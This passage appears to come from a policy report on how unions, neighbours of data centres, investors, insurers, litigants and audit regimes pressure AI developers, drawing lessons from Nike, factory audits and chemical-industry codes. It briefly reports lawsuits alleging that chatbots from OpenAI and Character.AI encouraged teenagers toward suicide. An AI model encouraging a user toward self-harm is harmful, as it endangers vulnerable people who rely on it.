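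Organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on technology that helps armies automate killing. Google's lawyers say staff can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and they are largely right about the law. By default, a union that wins recognition through the committee can make an employer bargain only about pay, hours and holidays. American law similarly leaves decisions about what to sell mostly to management. Parliament and Congress wrote these rules for people like Nike's workers, who were complaining about their own jobs.

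Google could still agree to more, perhaps in return for a quick settlement on pay. An individual right to refuse work would mostly protect the person who refused, because Google could reassign the work unless many people with the same skills refused together. A clause protecting contact with outside evaluators might do more for safety. Staff could discuss risks with named bodies, and if the company accused them of leaking secrets, an arbitrator would decide. A developer with nothing to hide would lose very little by accepting such a clause. It would be binding, like the agreement on AI that Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023.

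Korbak, Wang and Balesni had no such clause. California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so the only hearing the three could be sure of came from posting their letter on X.

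## Pressure from neighbours, investors, insurers and private lawsuits

People who live near a planned data centre can cost an AI developer money even if they don't work for it or buy its products. If they persuade the local council to refuse a permit, the developer can't build there. Investors, insurers and people with legal claims can also pressure developers, though usually less effectively.

### Neighbours

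The number of active local groups opposing data centres in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

Several organisations count the results. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, covers projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, as does the climate company Relae, whose figures appear in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

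| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April to June | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September | Cancellations after sustained opposition | At least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September |
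| Relae, via McLaren | July to September | 16 projects stopped | $64 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Part of the gap may come from the roughly 40 percent of projects that never publish a budget. Builders also abandon projects because they can't get electricity or tenants, so protests don't always cause the cancellations that follow them. Relae's cases are fairly clear, though, because local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans. Builders withdrew the other five.

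Heatmap reports that the largest American technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. A cancelled campus would have taken years to build, and its owner may put the same chips in another county, so cancellations do not show that opponents have stopped a third of that spending.

Even so, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation, twice the success rate of the boycotts in King's study. These victories are also easier to keep, because a town that has refused a permit only has to watch for construction, whereas Nike's critics had to find out whether Knight was honouring his promises.

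Voters have strengthened the movement against data centres. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reports that 43 of 44 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed in November 2026, with average support of 75 percent. New York had already paused state environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, has no data centre project to oppose but adopted a moratorium until 2031 because its water supply is limited.

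The companies have responded mostly with money. Meta and Amazon have each promised $1 billion to host communities over the coming years, and Google says its local programmes will reach $1 billion by the end of 2027, according to *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026). Together the three promises equal half a percent of what those companies and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also say they no longer ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. A trade association has spent more than $10 million on advertising. OpenAI has joined the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank in a lobbying group whose first task is to stop states from blocking data centres, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). Curi expects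 construction to slow but not stop.

### Can a fight about water make models safer?

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that anger about data centres and unease about frontier AI both arise because the people affected have no real say. If so, safety campaigners might find allies among people who live near data centres.

Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, which seems to support this, since most opponents can't be objecting to noise at home. But most Americans probably don't live near a data centre, whatever their opinion, and a new one can raise electricity bills across several states. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned water, energy or the environment, 22 percent mentioned quality of life and a fifth mentioned higher costs, according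 to Semafor.

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to combine the two causes in one bill. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress requires the federal government to approve AI products before release, protects household electricity bills, the environment and workers, and lets affected communities reject a project. The Associated Press judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Its prospects have improved a little since the midterm elections. Jim McGovern, whom the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez lists as a cosponsor of the House version, is the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms of debate there. But President Trump supports data centres and could veto the bill.

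Without such a law, a council mainly has power over land use. It can refuse a campus because of noise, traffic or demand for water. If it refused because somebody might misuse a model trained there, the builder would have a good chance of overturning the decision in court. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a builder makes enforceable promises to local people. A town could ask for a safety audit in such a contract, but it would then have less bargaining power to protect its water supply.

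Companies can also meet most local demands without changing their AI models. If a company provides its own power plant, recycles its water and pays for a new school, residents who joined the protest for those reasons have what they wanted and may well stop protesting.

People who only want AI to slow down gain something from every blocked project, whatever the neighbours' reasons for opposing it. But blocked projects probably affect frontier developers less than the totals suggest, because much of the world's AI computing power goes to other uses, and the leading developers can outbid many of those users when capacity is scarce.

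### Investors

Loss-making developers need investors' money, but so far organised investors have mostly asked technology companies to publish things.

The largest such effort is a coalition convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social issues. By November 2025 it included 64 investors who together managed $11.3 trillion. The alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 19 of the first 44 companies it approached published their first AI principles within about 18 months.

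Some of the 19 companies would have published AI principles anyway. Of the 200 technology companies the Alliance tracks, 33 had published principles in 2021 and 71 had by September 2024. If the 19 are among those 38 newcomers, they make up half of the group, although the coalition had targeted less than a quarter of the 200 companies. The coalition therefore probably helped, and some companies told it that it had. But investors chose which companies to approach, and the release of ChatGPT during these years gave every technology company a reason to publish something about AI.

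Publishing principles also takes little effort. Since 2024 the coalition has asked for more, including details of how companies apply their principles and who is responsible for them, and it has found large gaps. It has approached 76 companies since 2022, and 52 replied in some way. The biggest American cloud companies, which also build or finance frontier models, have largely avoided talking to it.

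Shareholders who get no reply can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Two of the best-supported proposals on AI came in 2024, when the AFL-CIO union federation asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it. The proposals won about 37 percent of the vote at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix. Those are high figures for proposals management opposed, and they put some pressure on a board. But most shareholder proposals are advisory, so directors can ignore even a majority.

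At some companies, outside investors can't outvote the founders. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls around 60 percent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Outside investors in either company can still embarrass management or sell their shares.

### What a share listing changes

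Anthropic and OpenAI plan to list their shares on the stock market, which would give outsiders several new means of pressure.

Shareholders could submit proposals if they had held enough stock for long enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, set the thresholds in 2020 at $25,000 of stock held for at least one year or $2,000 held for at least three. Campaigners who bought shares on the first day of trading would have to wait at least a year, which is a long time in the AI industry. The SEC has also made it easier for companies to leave proposals off the ballot.

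Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if they lose money because a company misled them. Suppose a developer announces that a model passed its safety tests, a leaked report shows that it failed, and the shares fall by a tenth. Shareholders would have an obvious financial loss and an established legal claim, even if the model had harmed nobody. The threat of such a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be accurate about safety, but it may also make its lawyers want it to say less.

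A stock market listing also makes it easier for shareholders to bring one kind of lawsuit under Delaware law. Both developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a private company they need 2 percent of the shares, which would cost $20 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, which a foundation or a wealthy campaigner could afford.

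Such a suit would still be hard to win. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. A board that discussed a risk carefully and released the model anyway would probably be protected.

Ordinary shareholders won't necessarily control the board after a listing either. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its business. Campaigners may find these bodies easier to persuade than a founder who controls the votes, since both exist to protect a mission. A listing also lets critics speak at the annual meeting, but most shareholders will have bought in expecting rapid growth and would lose money from a slowdown.

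Investors could have more effect by refusing to provide new capital, as the groups behind September's moratorium statement asked them to. Refusing works only if few other investors will replace them. So far developers have found plenty of willing investors, and investor alliances on climate have run into legal trouble for coordinating such pressure.

### Insurers

An insurer can charge a careless developer more before anything goes wrong. In an invented example, a developer wants $500 million of cover, and its insurer estimates a 3 percent chance each year of paying out the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $15 million a year and adds $5 million for its own costs and profit, so the premium is $20 million. If an outside audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1 percent, it can halve the premium to $10 million. The developer would then gladly pay a few million dollars for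 the audit, but it would not delay a major release to save $10 million.

Many insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. WR Berkley's wording was broad enough to exclude almost any claim involving a product that used AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

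These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital or bank that can't insure its chatbot may buy less AI or insist that the developer cover any losses, so the exclusions would indirectly cost the developer money. But an insurer that excludes a risk also loses its reason to inspect it, so it's possible that nobody will.

A few firms sell insurance that depends on testing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, that pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, audits AI agents against its own standard and sells insurance to companies that pass. Both mostly cover ordinary commercial failures, such as a customer service agent that invents a refund policy or leaks personal data. These examples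 show that insurers can tie cover to safety practice, at least when the possible loss is modest.

Frontier developers have already had trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement that year worth five times the $300 million figure.

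Catastrophes are even worse for insurers. Insurers can pay for house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down in any one year. But if thousands of companies use the same model and it fails, they may all claim at once. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the roughly $700 billion of capital held by all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

The developer has little reason to buy that much cover anyway. If it is worth $300 billion and causes $1 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $700 billion. Its shareholders would gain nothing from paying premiums to cover that loss.

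Nuclear power had the same problem, and American law now requires reactor owners to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. The whole industry shares the next layer, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law caps what owners owe beyond that. Insurers inspect reactors because they would pay for the first $500 million of damage from an accident. AI insurers could reduce the risk of a catastrophe if it had the same causes as smaller accidents, such as poor security. They would have much less reason to look for a danger that had never produced a claim.

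### What a claimant needs

To win money in court, a person generally needs an identifiable injury and a cause of action, which is a legal rule that entitles someone with that injury to a remedy. The authors who sued Anthropic had both. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

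American copyright law then exposed Anthropic to very large damages. Owners of registered works can choose statutory damages without proving their losses. These start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 books eventually on the list, the total could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and to destroy its pirated files.

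The settlement is large for a copyright case, but Anthropic could afford it. Three days before it became public, the company had announced $13 billion of new funding. The settlement was also less than Anthropic spent on research computing in an average month in the first half of 2026. The authors got compensation for past copying and gave developers a strong reason to buy their books. They did not stop Anthropic from training on books it obtained lawfully, and the case had nothing to do with whether its models were safe.

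Lawsuits over chatbots bear more directly on model safety. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had designed a defective product and failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company introduced parental controls within about a month of the suit. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in November.

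In another case, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her main claims and treated the app as a product for several of them. In October the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. The day before the October announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, so the company's decision can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

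These families got companies to change how their products behaved, which neither the authors nor the QuitGPT boycotters managed. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which helps people check what the company is doing as well as put pressure on it, although a settlement may keep those documents out of public view.

Somebody who fears a future catastrophe is in a much weaker position to sue. Federal courts hear claims only from people with a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a danger shared by everyone on Earth is hard to present as one person's injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 also had false entries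 in their files, but the court held that the risk of later harm from those entries did not by itself entitle them to damages.

A predicted AI disaster is far less certain than an existing error in a credit file. State courts can be less strict about who may sue, but an ordinary negligence claim still requires harm that has already happened. After a catastrophe, many people would have claims, but some might not be alive to sue, and the developer might be unable to compensate the others.

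Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let people injured in a smaller accident collect extra damages for the catastrophe the same conduct might have caused. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion instead. The expected value of that larger loss is $100 million, so the developer would owe $110 million. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it was still solvent.

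To apply this idea, courts would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. They also usually reserve such extra damages, called punitive damages, for reckless or malicious conduct. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is the ratio in this example. Legislators would probably have to change the law first, and even then courts could award damages only after somebody had been hurt.

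### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a business to raise money, which the charity's board controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Its investors wanted a conventional structure, and SoftBank said it might cut its planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

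A coalition of California charities and community groups objected that OpenAI was moving charitable property into private hands. By April 2025 more than 60 organisations had asked the state's attorney general to intervene. That month, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers made the legal case for keeping the non-profit in charge in a separate letter, "Not For Private Gain". On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge.

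The coalition could not have blocked the restructuring on its own. Its members had no votes at OpenAI, and state attorneys general are mainly responsible by law for protecting charitable property. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. Either could have gone to court and delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline. This gave them leverage over OpenAI much like the leverage Suffolk County and New York had over the Shoreham nuclear plant.

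Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans in 2024, before the coalition's main petition, and Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion. Some official resistance was therefore likely even without the campaign. Still, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company had changed its plan "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general, though he had an obvious reason to be polite about both. Most plausibly, the officials had the power to make OpenAI change course, while the campaigners gave them legal arguments and made a quiet, lenient settlement harder to defend.

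The attorneys general also negotiated the final terms, which allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the business's directors and received a stake of about 26 percent. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release. Several of the campaigners were unhappy with the result, pointing out that nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the non-profit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

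## Voluntary codes, audits and certification: what they changed

Companies that accept labour or environmental rules under pressure usually start by supervising themselves too. A code of conduct is a list of rules that a company sets for itself or its suppliers, on matters such as pay, working hours and safety. Nike wrote its first code for suppliers in 1992, six years before Knight's speech. Of the 1,241 companies in one S&P Global list, 880 had a supplier code by 2023, according to van Thiel. About 90 percent of the codes referred to child labour, forced labour and discrimination, but only 77 percent referred to the right to form a union.

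### From the code to the consequences

A brand usually makes its suppliers sign the code and then sends inspectors to check the workplace against it. The brand or the factory usually pays for this inspection, which is called a social audit. The inspectors walk around the factory, look through time cards and pay records, interview some workers and write a report with suggested corrections. In a survey by WRAP, which certifies clothing factories, the typical factory went through three to five audits a year, each lasting about two days, and almost always paid for them itself (*How Many Social Audits Are Enough*, 2023).

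Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) points out that even an excellent audit cannot force anyone to fix the problems it finds. Inspectors can only report them, and the brand has to decide whether to help the factory, warn it, stop buying from it or do nothing.

Certification adds a third party's statement that the factory meets a published standard. A factory that fails normally gets time to correct the problems. The certificate lasts six months to three years, and buyers who have never seen the factory may rely on it.

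Decoupling can mean adopting a rule on paper while practice stays the same, as when a factory keeps a second set of time cards for inspectors. It can also mean that a factory does everything the code requires but its workers are no better off, because the required steps don't address the cause of the problem. Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, use this second kind to explain why years of codes and audits have brought so little lasting improvement. This kind is also harder to rule out in AI, where a developer could honestly run every test in its safety policy and still miss the danger.

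### The factory that passed

On 20 August 2012, Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including safety. On 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* that many of them died behind locked exits.

Four organisations had a part in that certificate. Social Accountability International wrote the standard, and a sister body accredited the companies that certify factories. One of those companies, RINA of Italy, issued the certificate. A RINA subcontractor inspected the factory, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups.

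RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when the inspectors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. If so, its certificate was out of date almost as soon as it was issued. But a worker with five years at the factory told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came, which would mean the inspectors saw conditions staged for their visit. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire over an extortion demand, but arson does not explain why people could not get out.

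The factory's main customer, the German discount chain KiK, had relied on separate audits as well as the certificate. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said it had sent independent auditors to the factory four times, and that by the last visit, in December 2011, they had no outstanding fire-safety findings. KiK had therefore done roughly what campaigners ask brands to do. A survivor and relatives of the dead later sued KiK in Germany, but the court dismissed the case in 2019 because they had sued too late.

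### Nike's own records

Nike's inspection records offer better evidence of how often audits fail than a single disaster does. The company let researchers study these records, which covered more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) examined two measures that Nike's own staff had produced.

One measure of factory conditions came from Nike's most thorough audit, which took about 48 hours, covered more than 80 items and scored each factory out of 100. The 575 factories audited this way averaged 65 the first time, with scores from about 20 to 90. Nike audited 117 of them again, and they averaged 70, so conditions were improving by this measure.

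The other measure was a grade from A to D, which reflected local compliance managers' overall opinion of a factory based on all its audits and visits. Among 763 factories graded more than once, 22 percent finished with a higher grade than they started with, 42 percent with the same grade and 36 percent with a lower one.

Nike's compliance staff told the researchers that the mismatch arose because the thorough audit relied heavily on documents. Factories had learned to prepare their documents and coach their workers, they said, but the local managers knew the factories and were harder to fool. Nike was also becoming more demanding in these years, so a stricter manager might have given a lower grade to a factory that hadn't changed. The 36 percent therefore probably overstates how many factories got worse, but it is still a poor result for a company that had 90 compliance staff and had faced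 years of bad publicity.

Factories scored higher if Nike's production and purchasing staff visited them often, even when the researchers left out visits by the compliance team. Some of those visitors helped factories improve quality and plan their work, which reduced the need for overtime. Factories that sold a larger share of their output to Nike scored lower, so dependence on one customer evidently wasn't enough to make a factory comply. The researchers suggest that several brands inspecting the same factory may have put more pressure on it than one brand alone.

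Nike later tested the idea about production on a larger scale by encouraging its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that reduces waste and gives workers more skills and responsibility. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) covers more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries and compares changes at those that adopted the method with changes over the same period at those that did not. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations that mostly concerned wages and working hours. It had no detectable effect on health and safety.

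That difference makes sense if the factories were mainly responding to profit. A manager who has trained workers to do several jobs loses more when they quit, so has a reason to treat them better. A blocked fire exit costs the manager nothing until there is a fire. AI developers similarly have commercial reasons to make their models reliable and to stop thieves from copying them. They have less reason to spend money on preventing a rare catastrophe, so most of the incentive to do that would have to come from outside pressure.

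### What inspectors find and what they miss

Some auditors record more violations than others at the same factory. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. It compared audits of the same supplier so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

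| Difference between audits of the same supplier | Effect on the number of violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all female instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |

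Conflicts of interest therefore affect audits, but by less than many critics would expect. Reports list 5.9 violations on average when the factory pays, instead of 6.5, and that difference would not by itself change a buyer's decision. KiK arranged its own audits in Karachi, and they didn't help either. The study only compares one firm's auditors with each other, so it cannot show how many violations all of them miss.

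Repeat audits also recorded fewer violations, with about 2.8 fewer in a supplier's fourth audit than in its first. Either conditions had improved or managers had become better at preparing for visits, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of violations.

To estimate how much deception there was, Sarosh Kuruvilla and his colleagues at Cornell University persuaded companies to share confidential data, including 40,458 audits from 13 countries over seven years. About 45 percent of the audits relied on false or unreliable information from the factories, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half in China and India, which supplied 31,652 of the audits, so it must have been below 30 percent across the other 11 countries.

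The errors mostly made factories look better than they were. Unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than reliable ones did. A brand that averaged all its reports would therefore get too favourable a picture, and collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

*Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles 2021), a review of Kuruvilla's book, singles out its account of Chinese consultants who coach factories to pass audits even when conditions break the code. Recruiters may also hide abuses from the factory that hires the workers, leaving auditors little chance of finding them, according to Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), which draws on investigations in India, Malaysia and Myanmar.

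Other violations leave no record to falsify. When the auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh, 30 percent said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. According to Human Rights Watch, ELEVATE's audits there over the same period reported inhumane treatment of any kind in only 0.18 percent of cases. One figure counts workers and the other counts audit findings, so their ratio means little, but even moderately effective audits would not leave so large a gap. ELEVATE has acknowledged that social audits are not designed to detect harassment or forced labour.

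Longer investigations find more than standard audits do. One auditor told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the factory and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. A standard audit lasts a few days because a factory will rarely pay an auditor for three days when another auditor offers to do the job in one.

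### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a closer comparison for AI than the clothing industry. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates to 1989. Every member had to adopt its codes on pollution, safety and other matters. Nash, an American policy researcher, notes that trade associations write environmental codes when the public thinks their industry is dangerous or cannot be trusted. AI developers have the same problem, because one company's disaster would damage public trust in all of them.

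Each company that joins a voluntary code benefits when the other members follow it, but saves money by not following it itself. The companies with the worst records may even be the most eager to join, since they have the most to gain from a good reputation. The codes originally had no outside inspection and no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* used government data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies. Pollution was falling across the industry, but members were improving more slowly than non-members. The paper concluded that an industry cannot easily regulate itself without explicit penalties.

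Companies choose whether to join, however, and the ones that joined may have faced problems that would have slowed them down anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this using 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a parent company's decision to join that should have had no direct effect on pollution at a particular plant. Using only the differences in membership that these influences explained, they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. (They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is.)

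Perhaps membership in the codes satisfied the neighbours and regulators who would otherwise have pressed a plant to clean up. If so, companies that join a scheme without enforcement powers get some relief from pressure while doing very little in return, which should concern anyone considering a campaign for an AI code as a first step.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions cost it little and are easy to overlook. A weak code may be enough to spread good practice when companies already want the result.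 Similarly, an AI code might do more to prevent failures that developers would notice and pay for than to limit risks that fall mostly on other people.

The industry responded to criticism. In 2002 a trade association representative told the *Duke Chronicle* ("Fuqua study finds pollution problems") that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for all members.

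*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* estimates the effect of the 2005 change by comparing accidents at members' plants before and after it with accidents at similar plants outside the programme. The data cover 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) make a similar comparison for pollution, and report that some economists call voluntary programmes quite effective while others, "with equal conviction", call them useless or harmful. The 2005 change has not ended that dispute. Responsible Care's certifiers check that a member has a working management system, but a company can have one without setting itself demanding targets.

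### Forests in Mexico and Chile

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began in 1993 with more outside involvement than Responsible Care had. Environmental, social and business members each hold a third of its votes. Independent certifiers inspect a forest before its wood can be sold under the FSC label, then every year after that. Campaigners therefore had a label they could ask Home Depot to prefer.

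Two careful studies of the label's effect on forests reached different conclusions. In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter tracked certified and uncertified forests in Mexico over time and could not detect any effect of certification on deforestation.

Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin got a more encouraging result in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (2016). Timber companies in Chile had been replacing natural forest with plantations. Three private schemes were meant to stop this: FSC certification, a separate certificate backed by industry, and an agreement that environmental groups reached with large timber companies after campaigning among their American customers. They matched participating properties with similar ones outside the schemes and estimated that participation reduced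 deforestation by 2 to 23 percent, depending on the scheme.

The difference probably largely reflects who was clearing the forest. In Chile, the companies that wanted to sell to American shops were the ones converting the land, so the threat of lost sales gave them a reason to stop. In Mexico, communities that manage a forest for timber already have a reason to keep it standing, so there was probably less deforestation for certification to prevent. The farmers and ranchers responsible for much of the country's clearing had no interest in a timber label.

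The more collaborative Chilean schemes did better than the more confrontational ones. This does not necessarily count against confrontation, since companies may collaborate with one group because another is threatening them, as Baron's theory suggests.

### When audits lead to change

The Karachi audits and the Nike grades suggest that inspection by itself achieves little. Evidence from Gap, the American clothing company, shows unusually clearly what was missing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) used ten years of records from more than 1,000 Gap suppliers to compare factories that narrowly failed an audit with factories that narrowly passed. These factories should be almost identical, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the failing grade.

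Until mid-2016, Gap responded to a failing grade by complaining to the factory and helping it fix its problems. Failing grades had almost no effect on later compliance. From then on, Gap's purchasing department also warned failing factories that they could lose its business, and Gap dropped more of those that kept failing. Under the new policy, a failing grade improved a factory's later compliance by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and reduced its chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Data from Better Work, an inspection programme run by two international agencies, also showed the improvement, so the factories had not merely become better at passing Gap's audits.

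The result strictly applies only to factories near the pass mark. It also conflicts with the view, which had become popular among researchers and companies, that suppliers need patience and advice more than threats. Gap's suppliers had received such advice for years, and it seems to have become useful once orders were at stake.

Frontier developers have no equivalent of Gap, because neither their suppliers nor their customers have made safety a condition of doing business. If an auditor reported that a developer's testing was inadequate, the developer would lose nothing unless a large customer, an insurer or a government had already agreed to act on the report. Campaigners who win an audit should therefore ask at the same time what will happen if the developer fails it.

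Brands sometimes set prices and deadlines that make their own labour standards nearly impossible to meet. Suppose a factory has 150 workers, a 60-hour limit on the working week and an order that needs 18,000 hours of sewing, which it can finish in exactly two weeks. If the brand brings delivery forward by half a week, the factory has to either make everyone work 80 hours a week or send some of the work to a subcontractor that nobody inspects. Human Rights Watch reports that pressure on prices and deadlines gives factories a reason to hide violations, and auditors then blame only the factory. Kuruvilla recommends bringing the brand's compliance and purchasing departments together, since compliance usually has little influence over purchasing.

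The same conflict can occur within a single AI company. Its executives may promise thorough testing but choose a release date that leaves testers only two weeks.

Workers know about violations before any inspector does, but audits make little use of what they know. Interviews usually take place at the factory, where managers can see who is talking. The political scientist Anner found that auditors rarely detect violations of the right to organise, and that factories fix those violations least often. Without a union, workers have nobody to raise complaints on their behalf once the inspectors leave. Compliance with labour and safety laws rises significantly when workers can bargain with managers, according to a separate Cornell analysis described in The Conversation.

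Laura Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labor law* reports a trial among clothing factories in Bangladesh, where the law requires committees of workers and managers to deal with safety. Multinational buyers enforced this requirement first at a randomly chosen group of factories. Committees at those factories became more active and safety improved slightly, with no sign of lower wages or employment. The committees also stay in the factory after the auditors leave. At an AI developer, staff who are free to speak to outside evaluators could play a similar role.

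### The case for voluntary codes

Defenders of voluntary codes can accept most of this evidence and still argue that critics judge the codes by the wrong standard. Nike's managers at first denied responsibility for conditions at their contractors. By 2011, 95 percent of the largest American and global companies had a code of conduct, van Thiel reports. Few large companies would now publicly deny responsibility for their suppliers' conduct. Britain, California and France have passed laws on abuses in supply chains, and companies could comply more easily because they already had supplier lists and staff to check the suppliers.

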